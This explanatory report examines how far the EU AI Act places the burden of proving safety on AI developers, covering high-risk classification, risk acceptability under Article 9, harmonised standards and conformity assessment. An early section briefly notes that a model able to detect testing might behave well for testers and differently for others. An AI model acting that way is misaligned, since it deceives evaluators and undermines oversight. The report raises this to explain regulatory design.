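# How far the EU AI Act requires developers to show that AI is safe before release

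## What would it mean to make AI developers show safety first?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and similar products.

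A law can let a developer release a product until an authority shows that it is dangerous, or it can bar the developer from taking a step, such as release, until the developer has shown with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The second kind of rule is an affirmative safety requirement, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. How close the AI Act comes to such a requirement varies between parts of the Act and often depends on procedural details.

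### The idea of affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea for advanced AI. Under its proposal, regulators name the categories of risk that worry them and set an acceptable level for each. A developer must then show regulators that the way it builds and deploys its systems keeps each risk below that level. Its example ceilings are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These numbers are only illustrations and cover no stated period, so nobody could yet hold a developer to them. Nuclear regulation, one of the fields the paper draws on, is more exact. A reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years.

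The proposal rests on the idea that a lack of accidents is little evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Parts of the shuttle had eroded on earlier flights in a way that its designers had not expected, but without causing a catastrophe. Feynman argued that a fault nobody fully understands may still cause a disaster, even if it has not done so many times before.

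An AI model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well for testers and differently for everyone else, so test results alone would not show that it is safe. Wasil and colleagues suggest that regulators could also demand evidence about the model's internal workings, how the developer trained it, how well the company guards it against theft, how staff handle safety concerns, and how quickly the company could respond to an emergency. They conceded that, as of 2024, research into the internal mechanisms of models had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Any affirmative requirement for AI runs into this problem, because when the necessary evidence does not exist, regulators must either block the model's release or accept less than proof.

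Wasil and colleagues use "high-risk AI" differently from the AI Act. They mean highly capable systems that could endanger society at large, while the Act means systems put to a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, however modest their abilities. The proposal by Wasil and colleagues is therefore closer to the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models than to its rules for high-risk systems. But a legislature could apply the same principle to a program that sorts CVs and demand proof that it is safe.

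Three other kinds of rule resemble an affirmative requirement. A duty to manage risk obliges a company to look for dangers and reduce them, but the company can then go ahead without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. A duty to keep records obliges it to preserve evidence for anyone who asks later, whether or not that evidence shows that the system is safe. A licensing rule obliges it to get an authority's permission before going ahead. Licensing is one way to enforce an affirmative requirement, but authorities also grant licences on other grounds, such as payment of a fee or possession of a qualification.

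Wasil and colleagues contrast their proposal with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk. It includes the principle that development and deployment should stop where a system's risks are unacceptably high, but nobody has the power under it to decide that a company has reached that point.

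### Five questions, a medicine and a toy

Laws that make developers show safety first can differ greatly in how heavy a burden they impose. Wasil and colleagues cite both infant cribs and nuclear reactors as examples of this principle, but the burden on a crib maker is much lighter. Five questions bring out these differences. For example, under EU law, the answers for a new medicine are very different from those for a toy.

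1. Who must produce the evidence? For the medicine it is the company that wants to sell it, which has to report the results of clinical trials. For the toy it is the manufacturer, which analyses the hazards and tests the toy or pays a laboratory to do so.
2. Before which step? Both companies must have their evidence before they sell anything. The medicine company also needs permission earlier, before it tries the drug on people. The toy maker can build as many prototypes as it likes.
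3. Against what standard? The medicine's benefits must outweigh its risks, which experts weigh case by case. The toy must meet safety requirements in legislation, and technical standards turn these into things that a laboratory can measure, such as whether small parts come off in a child's hands.
4. Who judges the evidence? Public authorities assess the medicine and decide whether to authorise it. The toy maker may judge its own toy if it has followed official standards that cover the hazards, and must otherwise go to an independent body.
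5. What happens if nobody is persuaded? The medicine stays off the market. A toy whose maker judges it has only the maker to persuade, and once on sale it stays there until an authority finds fault with it and acts.

The toy maker has to prove that its toy is safe before the first sale, so on paper its position is similar to the medicine company's. The two differ in who judges the evidence and what happens when there is doubt. No official has to read the toy maker's file before the toy goes on sale, so any official doubts come afterwards, and officials have to deal with them alongside their other work.

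Treating toys this way is reasonable because their hazards are familiar, the standards are mature, and no authority could examine every new doll and scooter in advance without delaying many harmless ones. Medicines are regulated more strictly because their harms can be grave and slow to appear, and neither patients nor doctors can spot them by looking at the pill. Where AI belongs between the two depends largely on whether testers can measure its dangers reliably and whether providers can undo mistakes. If both are possible, the toy maker's regime may be enough. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

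### Systems, models and providers

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. A model is a component of such a system. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, states that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model and offers it in the EU therefore has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the chatbot.

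The duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The next covers high-risk uses, including software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates borrowers, and AI with a safety role in products such as surgical robots. The requirements that a provider must meet before sale apply at this level. Some of the remaining systems are subject to transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, and the rest are subject to hardly any duties. Duties for models depend instead on capability. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and providers of the most capable ones, the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have the heaviest.

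Most of these duties fall on the provider. This is the person, company, public authority or other body that brings an AI system or a general-purpose model to market under its own name or trademark, after building it or having somebody else build it. A provider that charges nothing has the same status as one that sells its product. The rules cover providers from outside the EU as soon as they place a system or a model on the EU market, according to the current text of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An organisation that uses somebody else's system in its work, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool, is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

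Most of the Act's duties are tied to one of two events, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Placing on the market is the first time anyone makes a system or model available on the EU market, that is, supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A free release can count, as can a download or access through an application programming interface, which lets other companies' software call a model that stays on the developer's servers. Putting into service applies only to systems, and covers a provider that supplies a system directly to its first user or uses it itself. Wasil and colleagues wanted developers to make their case before development as well as before deployment, so the Act usually requires evidence later than they would.

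Supervision follows the same division. National market surveillance authorities, which also police ordinary products, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone supervises general-purpose models. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to give the AI Office a larger role. The office now also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that their provider, or another company in the same group, developed, as well as systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The AI Office therefore supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model.

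### A law for products

The Act's core is by design closer to the EU's rules for toys than to its rules for medicines. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that its rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common approach to product safety. That framework rests on two laws from 2008 and a 2019 law on market surveillance.

Under this approach, legislators first set out in general terms what a product must achieve. Private standards bodies then work out the technical detail. The manufacturer assesses its product, sometimes with an outside body, and signs a declaration of conformity. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *EU Declaration of Conformity (EU DoC)*, the declaration identifies the product and the manufacturer, states that the product meets all the applicable requirements, and carries the signature and job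 title of someone who works for the manufacturer or its representative. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product and sells it. Market surveillance authorities check products already on the market and can order corrections or a recall.

The AI Act applies this vocabulary to software. The European Commission's text defines conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" for a high-risk system "have been fulfilled". This is partly affirmative safety, since the provider must complete the process before it places the system on the market. But the definition does not specify to whom the provider must demonstrate compliance. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and only some systems go to an independent body.

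Product-safety law is also meant to open borders to trade, and this purpose too affects the burden of proof. According to the Act's first recital, the Act ensures the free movement of AI-based goods and services, and member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. Once a provider has assessed its system and signed its declaration, it gains access to the whole EU market, and a national authority that wants to keep the system out has to find a ground in the Act.

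In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst criticize the Act's reliance on technical standards. They describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law surrounding soft technical standards, and they think this arrangement threatens both the substance of the rules and their legitimacy. For example, engineers can agree on how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but how much worse the tool may perform for one group of applicants than for another is a political question, and under the Act a technical committee may decide much of the answer. Kaminski and Selbst also object that the Act treats AI as a product when it often works more like a bureaucratic process that makes decisions about people. Although concern for fundamental rights is much of the Act's stated motive, it gives individuals no right of redress of their own.

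Kaminski and Selbst note that the rules for general-purpose models entered the draft later and depart from the product-safety framework. A model carries no CE marking, and its provider signs no declaration of conformity. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most have signed a voluntary code of practice as their way of doing so. The five questions therefore need separate answers for systems and for models.

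### When the rules apply

The rules for models came first. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* contains these dates:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission, through the AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
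| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I |

For the first year, providers of models had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with the developers of the most advanced models, and still prefers to try such talks first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, 2025).

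The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months. The European Union's legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. The product-safety approach needs both, because providers that assess their own systems need a standard to assess them against, and authorities have to check systems after they are sold.

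The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling units of the same type without any assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. But a private employer that buys a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could still be using it unchanged years later, without its provider ever having to show under the Act that it was safe.

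## What must a high-risk AI system satisfy before it is sold?

A provider has to show that its system meets the Act's high-risk requirements only if the system is high-risk, which the provider initially decides for itself.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

The first route covers products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk on this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The second route covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice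 and democratic processes.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the first route by redefining "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Software that triggers the brakes when a lift falls too fast meets this test. The amended Article 6 excludes systems that serve only convenience, performance or similar ends unrelated to safety, such as software that sends the lift to the ground floor before the morning rush. The provider determines the intended purpose, so its description of the product matters. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever the provider built it for.

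The Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

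### How a provider can exempt its own system

A system with a use listed in Annex III is not automatically high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts one that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
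- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work, so most tools that score individuals still count as high-risk.

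The provider applies these tests itself, and no authority has to agree with the result first. The provider must document its reasoning before it places the system on the market, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks. A provider that wrongly exempts its system therefore skips all the requirements described below until somebody notices. The Omnibus has also made errors harder for outsiders to spot by deleting two items from the registration form, including a short summary of the grounds for the exemption.

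The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples, and was still inviting comments on a draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, until 23 July. Under the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider".

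### What the provider must be able to show

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets one for the provider's organisation. Article 9, on risk management, is the most important for the burden of proof and needs separate treatment. The others, in the text that the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, come down to the following:

| Article | What the provider must have | How much is enough |
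|---|---|---|
| 10 | Relevant, representative data for training and testing, which it has examined for bias | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 11 | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | At least the contents listed in Annex IV |
| 12 | A system that logs events automatically | Enough to trace how the system works, given its purpose |
| 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output, including its accuracy | "Sufficiently transparent" |
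| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, override it and stop it | In proportion to the risks and the context |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" |
| 17 | A quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and complaints | In proportion to the provider's size |

Article 11 comes closest to an explicit burden of proof. It requires the provider to draw up the documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies, so merely describing the system is not enough. Article 12 only requires record-keeping. Article 15 concerns results, so a provider whose tool is often wrong cannot satisfy it with paperwork, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy for any use.

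The Act already let small and medium-sized companies provide the technical documentation in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". Article 17 still requires the same rigour from every provider, although a small provider can meet it with a smaller quality management system.

### Identify, reduce, judge and test

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It must estimate how serious these risks are, along with the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After release, it adds what it learns from monitoring. It must address the risks in a fixed order of preference: eliminate or reduce them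 through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them.

Under Article 9(5), risk management measures must be such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must meet this requirement before placing the system on the market, so on paper it may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. This is an affirmative safety requirement in the sense used by Wasil and colleagues, except that the wording does not specify who judges the risk or what level is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and for most uses in Annex III it also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

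Before sale, the provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose (Article 9(8)). A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants a program wrongly rejects, and a threshold is the value the result must not cross. Fixing both in advance stops a provider from seeing disappointing results and then deciding they are good enough. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and Article 9 does not require it to submit them to anyone before the test.

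Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Legislators may only have wanted to spare providers from answering for harms beyond their control. Read literally, however, the paragraph means that a danger no provider knows how to reduce would never be judged for acceptability, even though a regulator who wanted proof of safety would ask about it first.

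### A CV-screening tool in numbers

Suppose a company develops a tool that reads CVs for office jobs and rejects applicants it predicts will perform badly. Recruitment is in Annex III, and predicting how well a person will work is profiling, so the company cannot exempt the tool.

One risk the developer identifies is that the tool may reject qualified women more often than qualified men. Before testing, the developer decides that the tool may reject at most 10% of qualified applicants, and that the rejection rates for qualified women and men may differ by at most 3 percentage points. It then runs the tool on old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom experienced recruiters have marked as qualified.

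| | Limit | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men rejected | – | 70 (7%) | 80 (8%) |
| Qualified women rejected | – | 120 (12%) | 100 (10%) |
| All qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Gap between women and men | 3 points | 5 points | 2 points |

The first version meets the overall limit but fails on the gap. The company finds that the tool marks people down for career breaks, retrains it and tests it again on fresh applications. The gap shrinks to 2 points, although the tool now rejects slightly more of the qualified men.

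The second version passes if the company meant its 3-point limit to apply to the measured gap, which is 2 points. It fails if the company has to be confident that the true gap is below 3 points, because with samples of this size the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about half a point in women's favour to 4.5 points against them. With the same rates, the tool would need about 6,300 qualified applicants of each sex to pass that stricter test. The word "probabilistic" in Article 9(8) suggests that uncertainty ought to count, but the article does not specify a level of confidence.

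Testing for other kinds of bias may require sensitive data. The company can easily sort its applicants by sex and age, but to test for ethnic bias it may need their ethnic origin, which data protection law normally bars it from using. A new Article 4a, which replaces and widens an older provision, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it afterwards.

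The company must then judge the risk that remains. If employers run 50,000 qualified women and 50,000 qualified men through the tool in a year, it will wrongly reject 5,000 of the women and 4,000 of the men. If the company tells employers to have a recruiter reread the borderline rejections, and this reverses half of the wrongful rejections in each group, 4,500 will remain, with a gap of 1 percentage point between the rates for women and men.

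The company may argue that this is acceptable because recruiters working alone would have turned away 14,000 of the same applicants. A critic could reply that different recruiters make different mistakes, while a tool that many employers use may reject the same person at all of them. Article 9 does not settle which comparison is right. A competitor could also have set its limit for the gap at 6 points, and the first version would then have passed without retraining. An authority could object that 6 points is not "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a rejected applicant might have a claim under discrimination law, but either challenge would normally come after the sale.

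### When is a remaining risk acceptable?

Before the Act was final, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticised the Commission's draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this test unworkable because a provider can almost always reduce a risk a little further, if necessary by making the product slower, more expensive or less useful. Under a strict reading, a provider could therefore never show that it had done enough. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which brought in reasonableness and allowed providers to weigh costs against benefits. Courts already make such judgements in negligence cases, when they ask whether a careful person would have taken a further precaution. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to have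 a say, since deciding which risks are acceptable is partly a question of values.

The final text changed "possible" to "technically feasible", which is narrower but still doesn't mention cost. The sentence on residual risk has no reasonableness test either. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading one into it through the general EU principle of proportionality. It draws on the idea from safety law that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that test, a company has done enough when reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth, and it must spend more to prevent more severe harm.

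The choice of reading would matter to the CV company. Suppose it could cut the remaining gap from 1 point to half a point by spending two million euros on better data. If "technically feasible" means what it seems to mean, the company must spend the money. Under a test of practicability, it may not have to. The second reading is more practical, since few products would ever be finished without something like it. But the company would be weighing a precaution it has to pay for against harm to applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected.

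The draft technical standard on risk management leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable, even though such standards are usually expected to supply the missing detail. The draft is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, from the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to its scope, it "requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider therefore cannot use it to find out whether a gap of 3 points is too large.

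The draft standard has provisions on a management policy for setting acceptability criteria, on the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and on keeping a risk management file. It also defines objective evidence, and its informative annexes discuss how to set criteria where fundamental rights are at stake. An authority could use such a standard to catch a provider that had no criteria or ignored its own, but would find it much harder to fault one that followed lax criteria.

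One reason for leaving out the numbers is that a single level of acceptable risk could hardly suit exam scoring, border control and surgical robots alike. ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices, also leaves the level to the manufacturer. But an independent body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning for many medical devices, whereas most providers under Annex III will have no such reviewer. Another difference, according to the German engineering association VDE, is that AI providers must also decide when risks such as discrimination or intrusion into privacy are acceptable. Nobody has as much experience of deciding how much discrimination to tolerate as engineers have of estimating how often a pump will fail. Kaminski and Selbst feared that technical committees would settle political questions like this, but the committee has so far left the acceptable level of risk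 to the provider.

### How a standard moves the burden of proof

Standards also matter because anyone who complies with a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Ombudsman, many EU product laws have relied on these standards for technical detail since 1985. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, after which the presumption of conformity applies. Under the AI Act's version of the rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption holds "to the extent that those standards cover" the Act's requirements.

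The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must then disprove conformity. A provider that follows a cited standard has to show only that it followed it. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies in another way doesn't get the presumption and must show that its approach meets the law.

Together with a standard that lets providers set their own criteria, this could weaken Article 9 considerably. The CV company would choose a limit of 3 points, or 6, document the choice as the standard prescribes, and be presumed to comply. An authority could argue that, because the standard sets no risk levels, the presumption covers only the procedure and the provider must still prove that the risk itself is acceptable. The provider could answer that Article 9 requires only a judgement and that it has made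 one by the approved method. If the Commission cites the standard, an annex will map the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and its wording may determine how strong each argument is.

### Where the standards stand

By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so a company could follow it fully and still have a CV tool that rejects too many qualified women.

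The Act also leaves unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management under Article 17. Article 40 applies the presumption to the requirements in the section that ends with Article 15, and Article 17 is in the next section. The Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption of conformity for both sections, which suggests that legislators assume it covers quality management, but they left the original sentence unchanged.

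The risk management standard is further behind. The draft went out for consultation, known as the Enquiry, on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body DIN (2026) took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists publication for 30 March 2027. The Commission would then have about eight months to review and cite the standard before the rules for Annex III begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption, so the timetable is feasible, but it leaves providers little time to adapt their work to the final text.

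CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021, but the standards were still unfinished as the original deadline of August 2026 approached. This was one reason the European Parliament and Council postponed the deadline, which they feared would raise costs significantly if kept. Providers would still have had to show compliance in August, because the Act allows them to do so without standards, but they would have had to make the whole case themselves. Legislators chose to wait for the standards, which lighten this burden, so providers of high-risk systems have nothing to prove under these articles until the new dates. Those dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are late again. *Article 41* also allows the European Commission to adopt "common specifications" of its own in certain circumstances, which could fill a gap.

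CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to help the work catch up, an AI standard may skip the final formal vote if the Enquiry goes well, and the committee will then deal with the comments in the next version. The bodies call this measure exceptional and temporary. If they use it for risk management, someone who objected during the Enquiry that providers should not set their own acceptability criteria would have to wait for a second edition. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

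## Who checks a high-risk system before it is sold?

For most uses in Annex III, nobody outside the provider's company checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment, and the answer depends on why the system is high-risk. It differs for the CV-screening tool, a system that recognises faces in a crowd, and software that looks for tumours in lung scans:

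| | CV-screening tool | Face recognition | Lung-scan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Employment (Annex III) | Biometrics (Annex III) | Medical device (Annex I) |
| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, or the provider if it has followed official standards | A notified body |
| Procedure | Annex VI | Annex VII or Annex VI | The one in medical device law, with additions from Annex VII |
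| Rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private certification company, that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

### The hiring tool: internal control

The CV company follows a procedure called internal control, which consists of three checks set out in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the tool after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

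Under Annex VI, the company can assign these checks to staff who helped build the tool, and it need not send the results to anyone. The employee who set the 3-point limit for the gap between women and men could also confirm that the limit was appropriate.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that the company also has to assess its quality management system only once, whereas a notified body would return to audit it. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets certifiers, so they know these procedures well but are also part of the outside assessment system.

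### Face recognition: a choice that depends on standards

The rules for biometrics cover remote identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. They do not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A provider must use a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

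The Commission has not yet cited any standard for the requirements on the system itself, so the face-recognition company would need a notified body if the rules applied today. Once the missing standards are in place, the company could follow them in full and assess itself. This makes some sense, because outside judgement is most useful when there is no agreed way to test a product. But if the final standard on risk management still lets providers decide how much risk is too much, a company that follows the standards could set its own limit and avoid outside review.

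With a notified body, the procedure in Annex VII runs as follows:

1. The provider chooses a notified body and submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system.
2. The notified body assesses whether the quality management system meets Article 17.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
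4. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the system complies, it can request access to the model itself, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
6. It then audits the quality management system periodically and may test the system again.

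A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the provider needs a new assessment to extend it. This procedure is much closer to an affirmative safety requirement than internal control is, because the provider has to persuade somebody else before it can sell the system.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a market surveillance authority, which may be the national data protection authority, takes the place of the notified body. Public officials then examine the evidence before anyone uses the system, as they do for a medicine. But this too applies only when the provider goes through Annex VII, so a company that has fully applied the standards can still choose to assess itself.

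### The lung-scan software: one assessment under two laws

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, a notified body must assess software that helps doctors diagnose cancer, whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act adds its own requirements to this assessment so that manufacturers don't need a second one. The notified body therefore also checks, for example, whether the scans used to train the software were representative of the patients hospitals will use it on.

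Other products follow the procedures in their own laws. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and found that together they use all eight of the EU's standard "modules" for conformity assessment, but seldom the one that Annex VII resembles. Under some of them, the notified body examines the product without auditing the manufacturer's organisation. This may be enough for a lift, whose behaviour changes little after the inspection, but it is less suitable for AI that continues to learn or whose behaviour its own developer cannot fully predict. For example, a system that learns from decisions it has influenced may become more biased over time. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that assessment must cover both the system and the organisation behind it, and that both must be monitored afterwards.

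For AI in products, the original Act required checks of the technical documentation but no separate assessment of quality management. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have added that assessment but deleted the rules on checking the documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under some product laws, assessors could then audit a company without testing its AI system. The version that the European Union adopted in July 2026 requires both the documentation checks and the quality management assessment, and adds the periodic audits of Annex VII.

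Some manufacturers can still avoid a notified body. A toy maker may assess its own toy with high-risk AI if it has applied the usual toy standards, along with standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. This option is not available until the Commission has cited those standards or adopted those specifications.

Jacobs and colleagues also identify a gap that the Omnibus left open. When a product law waives third-party assessment, the AI in the product no longer counts as high-risk, so the manufacturer does not have to meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems either. This happens with most custom-made medical devices, even those in the highest risk class. There may be few such products, since manufacturers make each one for a particular patient on a written prescription. But they could include software for decisions about diagnosis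 or treatment in which, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, a mistake could kill the patient. They call the gap a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

### Does the Commission now assess systems itself?

The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for third-party assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises, such as those a company has built on its own general-purpose model. In practice, the rule mainly affects biometric systems, because most other systems in Annex III do not need a third-party assessment and the AI Office does not supervise a model developer's AI in medical devices and similar products. For example, the rule could apply if a chatbot developer added a feature that infers users' emotions, but the developer would assess a hiring tool itself.

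For the systems the rule covers, the Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the task from a body that performs it inadequately. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. Providers usually choose their own assessor, but the new text implies that the Commission will choose, which would make it harder for a provider to seek out a lenient body.

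### The declaration and the CE marking

When the provider signs the declaration of conformity after any of these procedures, it takes responsibility under Article 47 for the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. This is true even if a notified body has issued a certificate, so the CV company and the maker of the lung-scan software both make the final legal statement themselves.

A provider that supplies its system only digitally can use a digital CE marking, as long as people can easily find it through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. An employer who buys the CV tool will see a marking without a number, which shows that no notified body assessed the tool. Few buyers are likely to know this, and many may mistake the marking for official approval.

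### When a product changes

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. This means a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The requirement applies whether the provider sells the changed system or a customer keeps using it.

The CV company's tool can keep learning from each month's hiring decisions without a new assessment if the company defined and assessed these changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If the company later adapts the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, it has changed the intended purpose and needs a new assessment. An update that makes the tool faster but slightly less accurate for older applicants is harder to classify. Under internal control, the company decides for itself whether such an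 update is substantial, while under Annex VII it must tell the notified body, which decides.

### Exceptions in an emergency

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a system onto the market in its own country before the conformity assessment is complete. It may do this for exceptional reasons of public security, or to protect people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment is under way.

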